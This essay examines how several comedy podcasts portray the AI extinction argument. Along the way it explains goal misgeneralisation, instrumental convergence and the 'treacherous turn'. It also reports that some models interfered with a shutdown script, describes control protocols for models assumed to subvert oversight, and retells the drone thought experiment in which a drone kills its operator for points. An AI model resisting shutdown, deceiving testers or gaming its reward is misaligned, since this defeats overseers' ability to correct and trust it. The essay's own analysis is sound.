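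She thinks the label still works this way. People use it for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech, recommend videos and match photographs of faces. A single technology that did all of this would seem able to learn as flexibly as a person, but she says these are separate systems built for separate purposes. This is true of her examples, though it fits a modern chatbot less well, since the same model can translate, summarise and write code. A defender of the extinction argument would say that the worry is about this kind of system, not chess programs.

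Bender's reply depends on what researchers mean by "generalisation". They may mean that a system does well on examples held back from its training, or that one kind of algorithm works on many kinds of data. Both senses are straightforward. But some researchers want an algorithm that learns as flexibly as people do, and she thinks they have mistaken high scores on large or varied tests for progress towards it. She argues that without a theory of how a system produces its answers, a good score on a reasoning test may just mean that the tester has read reasoning into likely sequences of words. She also notes that funders in the United States and Britain cut AI budgets after critical reports in 1966 and 1973, both of which had found great enthusiasm and poor results.

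### "The AI Con"

Bender and Alex Hanna draw on this scepticism to attack extinction warnings directly in their book *The AI Con*. Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. The book opens in late 2023 at the eighth of nine Senate forums on AI that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, convened. Schumer asked the participants for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction, and their "p(hope)".

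Hanna told KQED that this was the wrong question. She wanted senators to ask about fake pornography made from pictures of real adults and children, automated targeting of weapons in Gaza, and software that judges students' exams. Her objection was that extinction warnings distract from problems like these. Bender added that the warnings are a form of marketing, calling doomerism "another kind of AI hype".

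Bender argues that boosters and doomers are two sides of one coin because both believe that AI "is a thing", that it is imminent and inevitable. They differ only over whether it will solve our problems or destroy us.

The comparison is unfair on the third point. The people who signed the pause letter in 2023, and the far larger number who have since backed a ban on superintelligence, are asking governments to stop something, which makes little sense if they think it is inevitable. Sharing a forecast also doesn't make two positions the same. An oil company and a climate campaigner may both expect the world to burn more oil next year. As with criti-hype, the important question is whether the shared forecast is false. To show that it is, Bender needs her arguments about language models, which the coin metaphor doesn't strengthen.

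Hanna also says that many boosters and doomers are the same people or move in the same circles, and that people who work on alignment often work for the companies, so they can't be said to oppose building AI. Her example is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario with two endings, one of which kills everyone. She says its lead author works at OpenAI, but this was out of date. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in 2024, the year before the scenario came out, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He also refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he believed refusing would cost him his shares, which makes him a poor example of a doomer with a stake in the product.

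Other parts of the book's argument don't depend on this. Hanna extends Merchant's theory about frightened managers to teachers, students and ordinary workers, who she says also fear missing out. Bender describes a sales technique she calls "citations to the future", in which a seller admits that a product has problems now but asks people to judge it by what it will do later. She says nobody excuses a new car's fuel consumption because a later model will use less.

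That is good advice for a buyer but less good for a government, which may have to decide what to do about a machine before anyone has built it. The signatories of the extinction statement also cite the future, but as a reason for caution, and the fact that they're talking about the future doesn't show that they're wrong.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor, both of Princeton, first came on the show to talk about marketing. Headgum's *Two Computer Scientists Debunk A.I. Hype with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor* covers products that sellers falsely label as AI, including some where hidden, low-paid people do the work. The two had written *AI Snake Oil*, a book on how to tell what AI can do from what it can't.

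Narayanan and Kapoor returned to Conover's show on 18 March 2026 to discuss extinction. The 77-minute episode, Headgum's *Debunking AI’s “Existential Risk” with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor* (2026), is available only as a recording and a description. In the description, Headgum complains of "completely hypothetical answers" to questions about the threat from AI and recommends the guests' essay "AI as Normal Technology" as an alternative to the idea of a potential superintelligence. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay in April 2025. It is the most developed case against the extinction argument that any guest has brought to the show, and in it Narayanan and Kapoor concede much more about AI than Conover does.

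Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and expect it to change the economy thoroughly, but over decades. They distinguish inventing a new method from building products with it, and both from the slower process of organisations learning to use those products. A laboratory can make a startling advance in a month, but a hospital needs longer to reorganise itself around that advance. Where mistakes can kill people, regulators and ordinary caution slow adoption further. They therefore don't expect a sudden moment at which the world has to be ready.

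Narayanan and Kapoor then attack the concept of superintelligence. People who make the extinction argument tend to place minds on a scale, with humans somewhere in the middle and future machines far above them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this scale is misleading and prefer to talk about power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people today are much more powerful than people were a thousand years ago because of their tools, and that AI is another tool. In their view, a clever system has only the power that people give it or fail to keep from it, so the thing to prevent is that transfer of power.

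Narayanan and Kapoor therefore claim that control does not require alignment. They use "control" to mean limiting what a system can do, whatever it is pursuing. Engineers already do this in many ways with machines and software they don't fully trust. They give a program only the permissions it needs, monitor and audit it, and fit circuit breakers that cut it off when something goes wrong. Similarly, a bank does not need to know that its clerks are honest if no clerk can move a large sum alone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of supervising AI in this way.

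Narayanan and Kapoor also think that ordinary caution would prevent the classic disaster in which a machine told to make paperclips turns the world into them, because a system that took orders so literally would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. The usual reply is that a more capable system might understand what people want, perform as expected during tests and do something else later. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that deception is a real problem, but they treat it as one for engineers, who can monitor systems both before and after release.

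Whether they are right depends partly on whether limits that hold against a clerk would hold against something much better than its supervisors at finding gaps in them. Researchers who worry about extinction have worked on control too. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, has designed methods for getting useful work from a model that is assumed to be trying to subvert them. Its researchers present these methods as suited to systems not too far beyond people and don't expect them to contain a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor would call superintelligence a fantasy.

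The other is whether companies would accept the limits. Supervision costs money, and a firm that hands decisions to its AI may outpace one that makes a person check them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that reckless firms often lose, and point to self-driving cars, where the more careful companies have outlasted some careless ones. They want regulators to make that outcome more likely. This is a reasonable hope, but the essay relies on firms and governments being fairly sensible about a technology. The show has spent years telling its audience that they aren't, so anyone who agrees with Conover about how tech companies behave ought to find the hope hard to share.

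### Where the guests disagree

Bender and Marcus disagree about whether to describe the brain as a computer, although both say that language models don't understand what they produce and Conover could easily present them as allies. In her encyclopedia article, Bender criticizes Marcus for writing in 2015 that if the heart is a biological pump, "the brain is a biological computer". She thinks this assumes what is in dispute, and places it in a long line of metaphors drawn from the technology of the day, going back to Descartes's hydraulic nerves.

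If the brain is a computer, another computer could in principle do what it does, and perhaps do it better. Marcus objects to the current method of building AI and has long argued for a different one, so someone who believes in superintelligence could accept all of his criticism and conclude only that superintelligence will take longer to build. Bender objects to the goal itself, and changing the method would not address her objection.

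Zitron and Mollick are further apart still. The premise of Headgum's *The A.I. Bubble is Bursting with Ed Zitron* (2024) is that AI may be too costly, unreliable and limited to repay the tens of billions spent on it, and that companies will soon run out of fresh training data. Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school and wrote a book on working with AI, expects a near future in which "everything will change all at once", according to WBUR's *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?* (2025). Yet he too makes a version of the distraction charge, telling WBUR that most public conversation focuses on potential catastrophes and too little on making the technology work for people. He had called AI's "apocalyptic" capabilities overrated in an earlier interview, summarised in *Five questions for Ethan Mollick* by Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service. So a person can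 think that extinction talk is a distraction and also that AI is very powerful, though Conover tends to treat the two questions as one.

The guests also disagree about motive, which weakens the charge that the warnings are marketing. Zitron's second interview, in February 2025, has "The AI Hoax" in its title. Three months later, Hao's was called "A.I. Companies Believe They're Making God", and according to its description Silicon Valley has started treating AI like a religion, "literally". The same people can't really believe this and also be perpetrating a hoax about it. Gebru's account is closer to Hao's. With the philosopher Émile Torres, she coined "TESCREAL", the acronym on Evans's reading list, to argue that the pursuit of human-level AI grew out of a family of futurist ideologies. This is a harsh account of the people who give extinction warnings, but it explains the warnings by their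 beliefs, without assuming they are selling anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the forecasts more than they doubt the forecasters' sincerity. They object to the method, and an honest person can make the mistake they describe. In a 2024 essay on p(doom), they argued that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of AI causing human extinction, because there are no past extinctions of this kind to count and no accepted theory to calculate from.

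Marcus is harder to place because he changed his mind about Altman. In May 2023 he testified to the Senate beside Altman, and volunteered that Altman's sincerity about his fears was apparent to anyone sitting that close. The following year he wrote in the Guardian that he and the senators had probably been played. By then he doubted Altman's honesty about money and regulation, but he didn't extend that criticism to the academics who had signed the same warnings. The description of Headgum's *The ACTUAL Danger of A.I. with Gary Marcus* also criticizes companies that talk about long-term risks and "conveniently overlook" misinformation, bias and scams. Those are the show's words and not necessarily his, and according to the same description he went on to list both short-term and long-term risks of AI.

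### Adler, Mollick and what came after

In the last two weeks of 2025, Conover interviewed two people who disagreed with him. The first, on 24 December, was Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI. He now works independently on what the legal site Lawfare called readiness for AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people in every area, when it introduced him on *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Adler, 2025). Mollick followed on New Year's Eve, in an episode called "An AI Expert Challenges an AI Skeptic". No transcript of either conversation has been published, so we can't tell what Conover conceded, if anything, but the episode descriptions show how he framed the conversations.

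The description of Headgum's *An AI Safety Expert Explains the Dangers of AI with Steven Adler* begins with lawsuits over users whom ChatGPT allegedly drove to suicide, then lists risks to mental health, to society and "the unknown risks". It doesn't mention extinction. Adler may well have raised it during the hour and a half, but listeners would expect an episode about present harms, in which a former insider confirms that OpenAI had been careless. Conover was more generous to Mollick, inviting him to challenge Conover's "skeptical view on AI" on the premise that the technology will outlast any bubble. The title of Zitron's episode contains no such concession.

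If either guest changed Conover's mind about extinction, the change didn't last long or didn't reach the people who write the titles. A week after Mollick's episode, he was a guest on Zitron's podcast, *Better Offline*, at the Consumer Electronics Show. Apple lists him in three instalments, two of them with Evans. In March his own guests were Narayanan and Kapoor, and the episode's title included the word "debunking". Both accept that AI will transform the economy, so Conover may have changed his mind somewhat about what the technology can do, but not about whether it could kill everyone.

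Conover isn't generally averse to discussing the end of the world. On 28 January 2026, five weeks after the Adler episode, he interviewed the journalist Annie Jacobsen about her book on how a nuclear war might unfold. The episode description warns that the end of civilisation at the touch of a button is "more real than we think". Her book is a scenario, as *AI 2027* is, and nobody on the show seems to have objected to that. One obvious difference is that nuclear weapons exist. But the extinction statement called for the risk from AI to be treated like the risk of nuclear war, and Conover has given an episode to nuclear war but, judging by the descriptions, not to extinction from AI.

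### The choice of experts

A listener who heard about AI only from *Factually!* would have little idea why intelligent people believe the extinction argument. The guest list doesn't include Bengio, Hinton, Russell or Yudkowsky. The hosts also appear on each other's shows. Conover interviews Zitron, and Zitron interviews Conover and Evans.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. A host can only interview people who say yes, and there is no public record of whom Conover has invited. Many guests had a book to promote, and until 2025 nobody who thinks AI will kill everyone had written a bestseller for general readers. The show has also acknowledged that experts disagree. Its description of the 2023 episode with Bender and Gebru calls AI a subject on which "even those who understand it" are in total disagreement, then promises to reveal what everyone gets wrong.

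Bender and Hanna's complaints suggest a better defence: people who worry about extinction already had a platform. A Senate majority leader was asking witnesses for their p(doom). The companies employ people to work on alignment, and their chief executives can get a warning into newspapers around the world by signing a one-sentence statement. A comedian who interviews a linguist for an hour is correcting that imbalance, and has no duty to give the people who worry about extinction more airtime.

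This argument has some merit. It applies well to Altman, who doesn't need Conover's help, but less well to Adler or Kokotajlo, who lost their influence inside the industry when they left it. The Senate evidence is also weaker than it sounds, because only one of Schumer's nine forums was mainly about catastrophe. The others covered subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright, which are largely the subjects the comedians wanted people to discuss.

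The defence is also about the media as a whole, while the complaint is about what one audience hears. Viewers who don't watch Senate forums won't hear the other side there, but they could have heard it in Hank Green's interview with Nate Soares. To offer similar balance, Conover would have had to let a guest make the case at length and then ask that guest hard questions. The Adler interview may have come close, but nothing in its description suggests that Conover tried.

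## The extinction argument and how accurately the shows present it

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the extinction argument roughly its modern form in a 2008 paper called "The Basic AI Drives". He argued that a sufficiently advanced chess machine, built without special precautions, would resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other computers and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to, because they would help it win games.

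The philosopher Nick Bostrom expanded the idea into a book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. Yudkowsky and Soares retold it for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They focus more on how companies now train AI, which Omohundro and Bostrom wrote too early to say much about.

### A delivery company and its AI manager

The extinction argument starts from the observation that companies are building AI systems that pursue goals. A system pursues a goal in this sense if it picks actions that bring about some result, and picks different ones when something gets in the way. A chess program pursues checkmate this way without feeling anything about it. A chatbot that answers one question and stops hardly counts, but a system that runs a delivery company for months, hiring vans and finding another route when a bridge is out, does. The company has a good reason to want such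 a system, since one that had to ask a person about every van would save it little money.

The company then has to train the system, because nobody knows how to write "run this business well" as a program. It puts the system through millions of simulated days, scores each day by the share of parcels recorded as delivered on time, and adjusts the system so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. By the end the system scores very well, but the company can't tell whether the system is pursuing parcels on doorsteps or database entries that say "delivered". The two always went together in the simulation, so the scores would be the same either way. In real life they don't always go together, because drivers sometimes mark parcels as delivered before dropping them off.

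Soares sums this up by saying that companies grow AI systems rather than craft them, a contrast that came up in his interview on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). The interview also covered his comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which left people with a liking for sweetness that many now satisfy with sweeteners containing almost no energy. Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced a small version of the problem in 2022 by training a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ran skilfully past it to the far end.

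A very intelligent system might work out what the company had meant, but Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, and that knowing what people want is different from pursuing it. A good swindler, for example, understands what his victims want without trying to give it to them.

Whichever goal the delivery system ended up with, more vans, money and computing power would help it. Shutdown would not, because a system that is off can't deliver or record anything. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals have reasons to seek many of the same things along the way. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. None of this requires a survival instinct. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch the coffee, which has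 a reason to avoid being switched off because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

On its own, instrumental convergence only describes what would be useful to a system. A simple system won't work out that being shut down would stop it from finishing its task, and Omohundro described his drives as tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. Early experiments have found both the tendency and a way to counteract it. Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported in 2025 that some OpenAI models working on maths problems interfered with a script that was about to shut them down, in some runs even after being told to allow it. Two researchers at Google DeepMind saw similar behaviour in one of the company's models. They blamed confusing instructions, because the model complied once they told it clearly that the shutdown came first. That counts against a drive to survive, but the argument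 doesn't require one, since a model that avoids shutdown in order to finish its maths problems is doing what Omohundro described. It is reassuring that a clear instruction was enough to stop the model, provided that clear instructions keep working on more capable systems.

So far, people could still stop the delivery system. The argument becomes frightening only if AI gets far better than people at business, engineering, persuasion and breaking into computers. Until then, a system that had the wrong goal and understood its situation would do best by behaving well, because its owners would shut it down if it grabbed too much too early. Its behaviour might change once nobody could stop it, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". If he is right, years of delivering parcels on time would be weak evidence of what the system would do then.

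According to the argument, once AI is that capable, people lose control and may well die. They are an obstacle because they can switch the system off, and they also take up land and electricity. Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine in March 2023 that such a superintelligence would neither love nor hate people, but could use their atoms for something else. It wouldn't need robots at first, because a program with money can hire people.

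Many readers will stop believing the example here, because a parcel manager doesn't seem to need the whole planet. Proponents answer that some goals have no natural stopping point. A system that pursues as many deliveries as possible, or the greatest possible certainty that its records are safe, can always use more resources. A system that delivered today's parcels and then stopped would be much less worrying. But the company would have to instil that goal by training, and it has no reliable way to check whether the training worked.

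### How sure the proponents are

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They want governments to stop the work by treaty. Most people who accept the argument are less certain. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument into six claims, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities. For instance, he gave 40 per cent to the claim that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. He got a chance of about 5 per cent that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and later raised it to more than 10 per cent.

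The main disagreement is about how much warning people will get. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI could become overwhelmingly capable before anyone learns to check what goal its training has produced, leaving no chance to recover from the first serious mistake. Moderates tend to expect weaker systems to misbehave first, in ways that researchers can study and correct. Russell also thinks there may be a technical solution, which is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to let people switch them off.

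Russell set this out in *Human Compatible* in 2019, in a considerably different tone from Bostrom's. *Book Review* (2020), on the blog Slate Star Codex, called Russell's work a "bizarrely normal, respectable book" that the reviewer could imagine a parent nodding along to, although it still contained all the odd ideas about superintelligence. Bostrom had taken a risk with what the reviewer called a crazy-sounding warning.

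Some proponents have also criticised the argument. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel thought working on AI was among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny given how much effort was based on them. He found very little written on the subject apart from Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* called the projected results in Yudkowsky and Soares's book terrifying but "not all equally convincing".

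Comedians could have borrowed plenty of objections to the extinction argument, many of them from people worried about AI. They could have asked, for example, why misbehaviour wouldn't show up early, or why a delivery system would have an unlimited goal.

### What the shows say about the steps

In the lines that Harrison Dupré quotes, Conover says hype has made people worry that superintelligent AI is "right around the corner" and that "the robots are gonna take over". This is probably a fair description of what many people were worried about in spring 2023, but it is a poor description of the extinction argument, because it adds robots and a short timeline and leaves out any reason why a machine would take over. Conover then calls the whole idea "bullshit", which dismisses both the popular fear and the argument.

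Conover's own account of the real risk is closer to the extinction argument than he seems to notice. He says dumb companies are lying about what their broken technology can do. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with him about how capable the technology might become, but they too fear companies that oversell a system they don't understand and then put it in charge of something.

The published line from Some More News about "some rich people" offers less to compare with the extinction argument. The phrase "destroy civilization" names the right kind of outcome, but the line doesn't explain how it would happen. Johnston may or may not have explained that during the hour.

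Evans comes closest to stating the argument, in the June 2023 episode of It Could Happen Here, while explaining why nobody should worry about it. He was correcting the story about the AI weapon. By his account, the Air Force planner had said that the weapon might attack its operator "in order to optimize for this kind of result", which is an example of instrumental convergence. Evans called it "not scary" because it was only people talking through a flow chart of possibilities.

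The original story contains more of the argument than Evans repeated. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of testing AI for the US Air Force, had told a conference in London about a drone that scored points for destroying missile sites. Its operator sometimes refused permission to fire, which made it lose points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. Hamilton later said he had misspoken, and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military.

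Evans was therefore right that nobody had run the simulation, and right to scorn the outlets that reported it as a real test. But Hamilton said the Air Force wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. Engineers are supposed to talk through flow charts of how a weapon might fail, ideally before building it. Evans seems to partly agree, since he says in the same passage that "we shouldn't give AI the ability to like kill people".

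Later in the episode he says that AI is more "a paint brush than a painter", a tool that people will use, often to make products worse, and not an intelligence that could overtake humanity. This is a real objection to the first step of the argument, because a paintbrush doesn't pursue goals. He also says that the systems the "stochastic parrot" paper described have no "intention", which a sceptic could develop into a substantial objection. If a language model has no stable goal and only continues whatever text it receives, the argument as it stands doesn't apply to it.

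Seven months later, on Behind the Bastards, Evans described companies trying to turn AI from a tool into something that acts on its own. The gadget that ordered its maker a pizza was meant to run "AI agents" that would act for their owners online, booking flights and planning holidays. Evans disliked the idea of giving AI the power to choose. His guest, Ify Nwadiwe, said that AI is fine as a tool in human hands, but that the trouble starts when people give it free rein. Evans compared AI to the gun on his table and said that not knowing how to regulate AI was no reason not to try. Neither connected these points to extinction, though a proponent of the extinction argument could have used all of them.

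The line about an AI "going crazy and killing us all" comes from the same episode. Evans is paraphrasing a lawyer at Nvidia, so it would be unfair to treat the line as Evans's considered view. It is still misleading, because the delivery system in the example is very good at what it does, not crazy. A system that did go crazy would be easier to notice.

The table marks each step for the sources that contain enough to judge. "Omitted" appears only for Evans, because his two episodes have full transcripts. The last column covers "AI as Normal Technology", the essay Conover's guests came to discuss in March 2026, because nobody has published a transcript of the interview.

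| Step | Conover's 2023 video | Evans's two episodes | His 2026 guests' essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies build systems that pursue goals | Not in the quoted lines | Stated, about a gadget | Stated |
| Training leaves the goal uncertain | Not in the quoted lines | Omitted | Answered |
| Most goals make resources and avoiding shutdown useful | Not in the quoted lines | Stated, then dismissed | Answered |
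| AI becomes far abler than people | Distorted | Stated, as accelerationists' belief | Answered |
| People lose control without any malice | Distorted | Distorted | Answered |

The essay differs from the rest because Narayanan and Kapoor examine the argument's steps in order to reject it, mainly by denying that a clever system must also be powerful. Evans leaves out the most important step, the one about training. Without it, a listener won't know why a company would build a machine with the wrong goal, and will naturally assume that the machine would have to turn evil.

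### Machines with a grudge

Evans sums up the warnings as a fear that AI could become "our new god king and destroy us all". On *Behind the Bastards*, he and Nwadiwe discuss Warhammer 40,000, a game whose backstory includes thinking machines that turned on and murdered people, and Evans traces the idea to the novel *Dune*. These are stories about revolts, but the machine in the extinction argument has nothing to revolt against and may not be aware of anything.

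Some publications make this mistake too. New Statesman (2025), Lawfare and the Las Vegas Review-Journal bring up a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk when they write about Yudkowsky. In it, a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help create it. A user of Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong posted the idea, and Yudkowsky made it famous by deleting the post and banning discussion of it. The Basilisk chooses whom to punish based on what they did, but the system in the extinction argument doesn't care about anyone, so a reader who learns about the Basilisk first will have the wrong idea about the danger.

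Evans had a better comparison in his own script. While discussing the philosopher Nick Land, whose writing influenced the accelerationists, he read out the writer Santi Ruiz's summary of Land's idea that capitalism is a kind of machine intelligence. On this view, something that "doesn't care about you" is colonising people and values them only as hosts. Apart from the part about hosts, this is roughly what Yudkowsky says about superintelligence.

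Left-leaning audiences already understand how an oil company, or an insurer that refuses claims to make money, can do enormous harm without hating anybody. In 2017, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang used the resemblance between corporations and a dangerous AI against the extinction argument, suggesting that technology executives who imagine an AI that will stop at nothing are really imagining their own companies. He may be right about the executives, but if a corporation can pursue profit past the point where it harms people, a machine doing something similar is not obviously a fantasy. The comparison is imperfect, since a corporation consists of people who can refuse to go along, and a superintelligence might not need any people.

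### Two movements with one past

The January 2024 *Behind the Bastards* episode is about accelerationists, and on the whole Evans describes them accurately. He quotes Andreessen and Land at length and doesn't attribute their views to Yudkowsky. He describes an AI cult whose members expect a machine god and, in some cases, would accept human extinction to get it. But he doesn't mention that many of the people who expect such a machine are trying to prevent it.

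The first five entries on the reading list that Behind the Bastards published with the episode have the same gap. They are an article about cults, two pieces on the beliefs of technology's leaders, a newspaper report on effective accelerationism and that movement's own newsletter. One of the two pieces on beliefs is about TESCREAL. The description of *Understanding TESCREAL with Dr. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres* (2023) explains that the letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Treating these as a single group makes it easy to miss a disagreement within it.

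The bundle isn't invented, however. Konstantinou writes in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that as a teenager Yudkowsky devoted himself to creating superintelligence and imagined superior digital beings that would replace people or merge with them and colonise the galaxy. *The AI Doomers* (2025), a podcast episode in which Soares and another campaigner, Connor Leahy, explain why they want a global halt, traces the movement back to the Extropians of the 1980s, who were extreme technological optimists. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky and other rationalists at first hoped to find ways of constraining AI, but gradually grew more pessimistic as they came to fear that AIs would be better at manipulating people than people would be at controlling AIs.

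Critics are right that accelerationists and the people who want AI stopped share intellectual origins, vocabulary and a belief that superintelligence is possible. If superintelligence is impossible, both groups are wrong. Critics may also reasonably distrust Yudkowsky for having held two opposite positions so confidently. But he gave up the project he had built his life around because he decided that it would probably kill people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he is promoting it. The two movements also now ask governments for opposite things, so audiences need to be able to tell them apart to decide which to oppose.

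### Rich donors and the far future

The *Some More News* episode's description is partly true. *New Statesman* notes that the investor Peter Thiel provided early money for Yudkowsky's institute. Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute, and Musk gave it $10 million in 2015. The grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has given the Center for AI Safety several million dollars. Sam Bankman-Fried paid for work on AI safety before his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed and a jury convicted him of fraud. Without money from a few very rich people, there would have been far less research on this subject, and a programme that examines power is right to ask what they got in return.

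Thiel now says that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist", as *New Statesman* reports, while the institute he helped to fund is asking for the strictest regulation anyone has proposed. His funding doesn't seem to have determined the institute's position.

More importantly, a rich person can believe something true. Knowing who paid for a claim is a reason to check it carefully, but someone still has to check it. The *New Statesman* reviewer skips this step, granting that Yudkowsky writes about death and extinction but declaring that "he is not, however, a serious person" and that treating him as one harms everybody. Even if all of that is true, readers still don't know whether the delivery company can tell what its system is pursuing.

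Longtermism raises a similar problem. It is the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now, largely because so many people could live in it. Evans doesn't use the word in either transcript, but he says accelerationists want to go faster because they hold a related belief, that nothing matters more than extending the "light of consciousness" to the stars. So concern for the far future can push people towards building superintelligence or away from it, depending on what they expect to happen and whether they mind if machines replace us.

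The extinction argument does not depend on longtermism. It is a prediction about what certain machines would do, and it is true or false regardless of how much anyone values people in the far future. Nor does a person need longtermism to care about extinction. About eight billion people are alive today, and most of them want to keep living. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing them all amounts to eight million deaths on average, which is reason enough to worry without counting anyone not yet born.

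Longtermism matters more to the extinction argument when the probability of extinction is tiny. Someone who counts trillions of possible future people can make a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction outweigh almost any suffering in the present. Gebru and Torres are right to find this alarming, and theirs is a good objection to setting priorities that way. But the objection has little force against Yudkowsky and Soares, who think AI will probably kill everyone now alive, or against Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10 per cent.

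### What the audience had already heard

A defender of the shows could say that this criticism holds comedians to the wrong standard. Comedians respond to the claims their viewers have heard, and in 2023 those claims came mostly from executives. The extinction statement was one sentence long. The description of Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quotes Amodei putting the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and 25 per cent, with no argument for the figure. If the head of an AI company puts the chance of disaster that high and keeps developing AI, a comedian can fairly make fun of him without first reading *Superintelligence*.

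This defence works well for Conover's 2023 video, which was mainly about products. The pause letter had not set out the steps of the argument, and neither had most of the news coverage. The defence also works for Evans's treatment of the drone story, since he was correcting what his listeners had read. The proponents are partly to blame, because they spent years explaining the argument mostly to one another and then finally reached a mass audience with a statement that gave no reasons.

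The defence is weaker when a show goes beyond mocking the executives and tells viewers that the danger is imaginary. Conover made his name by explaining why common beliefs are wrong, and *Some More News* bills itself as "always well-researched". Both shows normally look beyond press releases. If a pharmaceutical executive explained badly how a drug works, the researchers on either show would presumably look it up.

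It is weaker still for later episodes. By March 2026, when Conover gave 77 minutes to existential risk, Yudkowsky and Soares had published a book that set out the whole argument for people with no technical background. In its description of the episode, Headgum first asks whether AI will obliterate humanity and then whether it will destroy all our jobs, as if both questions might have the same answer. It presents the guests' view as the "rational and evidence-based" alternative. Narayanan may well have explained the argument fairly before rejecting it, since he had practice from Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), in which two hosts asked him and Kokotajlo to look for common ground. That podcast was also meant for a general audience, and the episode came out sixteen months before Conover's.

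## Whether extinction warnings serve AI companies

A comedian can describe the extinction argument badly and still be right that frightening talk is good for business. Critics have accused AI companies of using fear as publicity in several cases since 2019, when OpenAI first held back a language model. Most of these cases involve dangers well short of extinction, such as spam, hacking and competition from China, and a company could profit from alarm about those dangers but lose from alarm about extinction.

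### GPT-2 and the talking unicorns

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and said it would publish only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing, but it did not mention extinction. OpenAI also admitted that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that even on familiar subjects only about half of the model's attempts were reasonable.

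The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described a flurry of press coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". People soon accused OpenAI of chasing hype, and KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) discussed the accusation. The former OpenAI intern who wrote it had spent part of 2016 searching his own system's output for one plausible sentence, and GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns shocked him. The digital rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up.

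OpenAI had no product to sell when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, but it did need staff and money. The announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm the following month, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. The publicity may have helped, although Microsoft could judge a language model without relying on press coverage.

Others also held back large language models, without sharing in OpenAI's publicity. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* says that the start-up Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2, and that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute withheld the large versions of their own similar model. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the complete model, some of which also released theirs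 in stages.

OpenAI published the full model after nine months. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though OpenAI's research partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. The warning brought OpenAI publicity and looks premature for that model, but OpenAI was broadly right about where the technology was going. The dangers it listed in 2019 are much like what people now do with GPT-2's successors, and Evans had a similar worry in 2023 when he complained that AI would fill the internet with junk.

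### Licences in Washington, exemptions in Brussels

Altman told a Senate committee on 16 May 2023 that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke those licences. This proposal is an obvious place to look for regulatory capture, because a large firm could easily afford the lawyers that licensing requires, while the expense might put a small firm out of business.

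Five weeks later, Time published documents showing what OpenAI had asked for in private. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported that three of the company's staff had met European Commission officials in June 2022 because they were worried that the planned AI Act would class general-purpose systems as "high risk", which would bring strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. That September the company sent a seven-page paper in which it argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". It asked officials to scrap an amendment covering systems whose output people could mistake for human work, and wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

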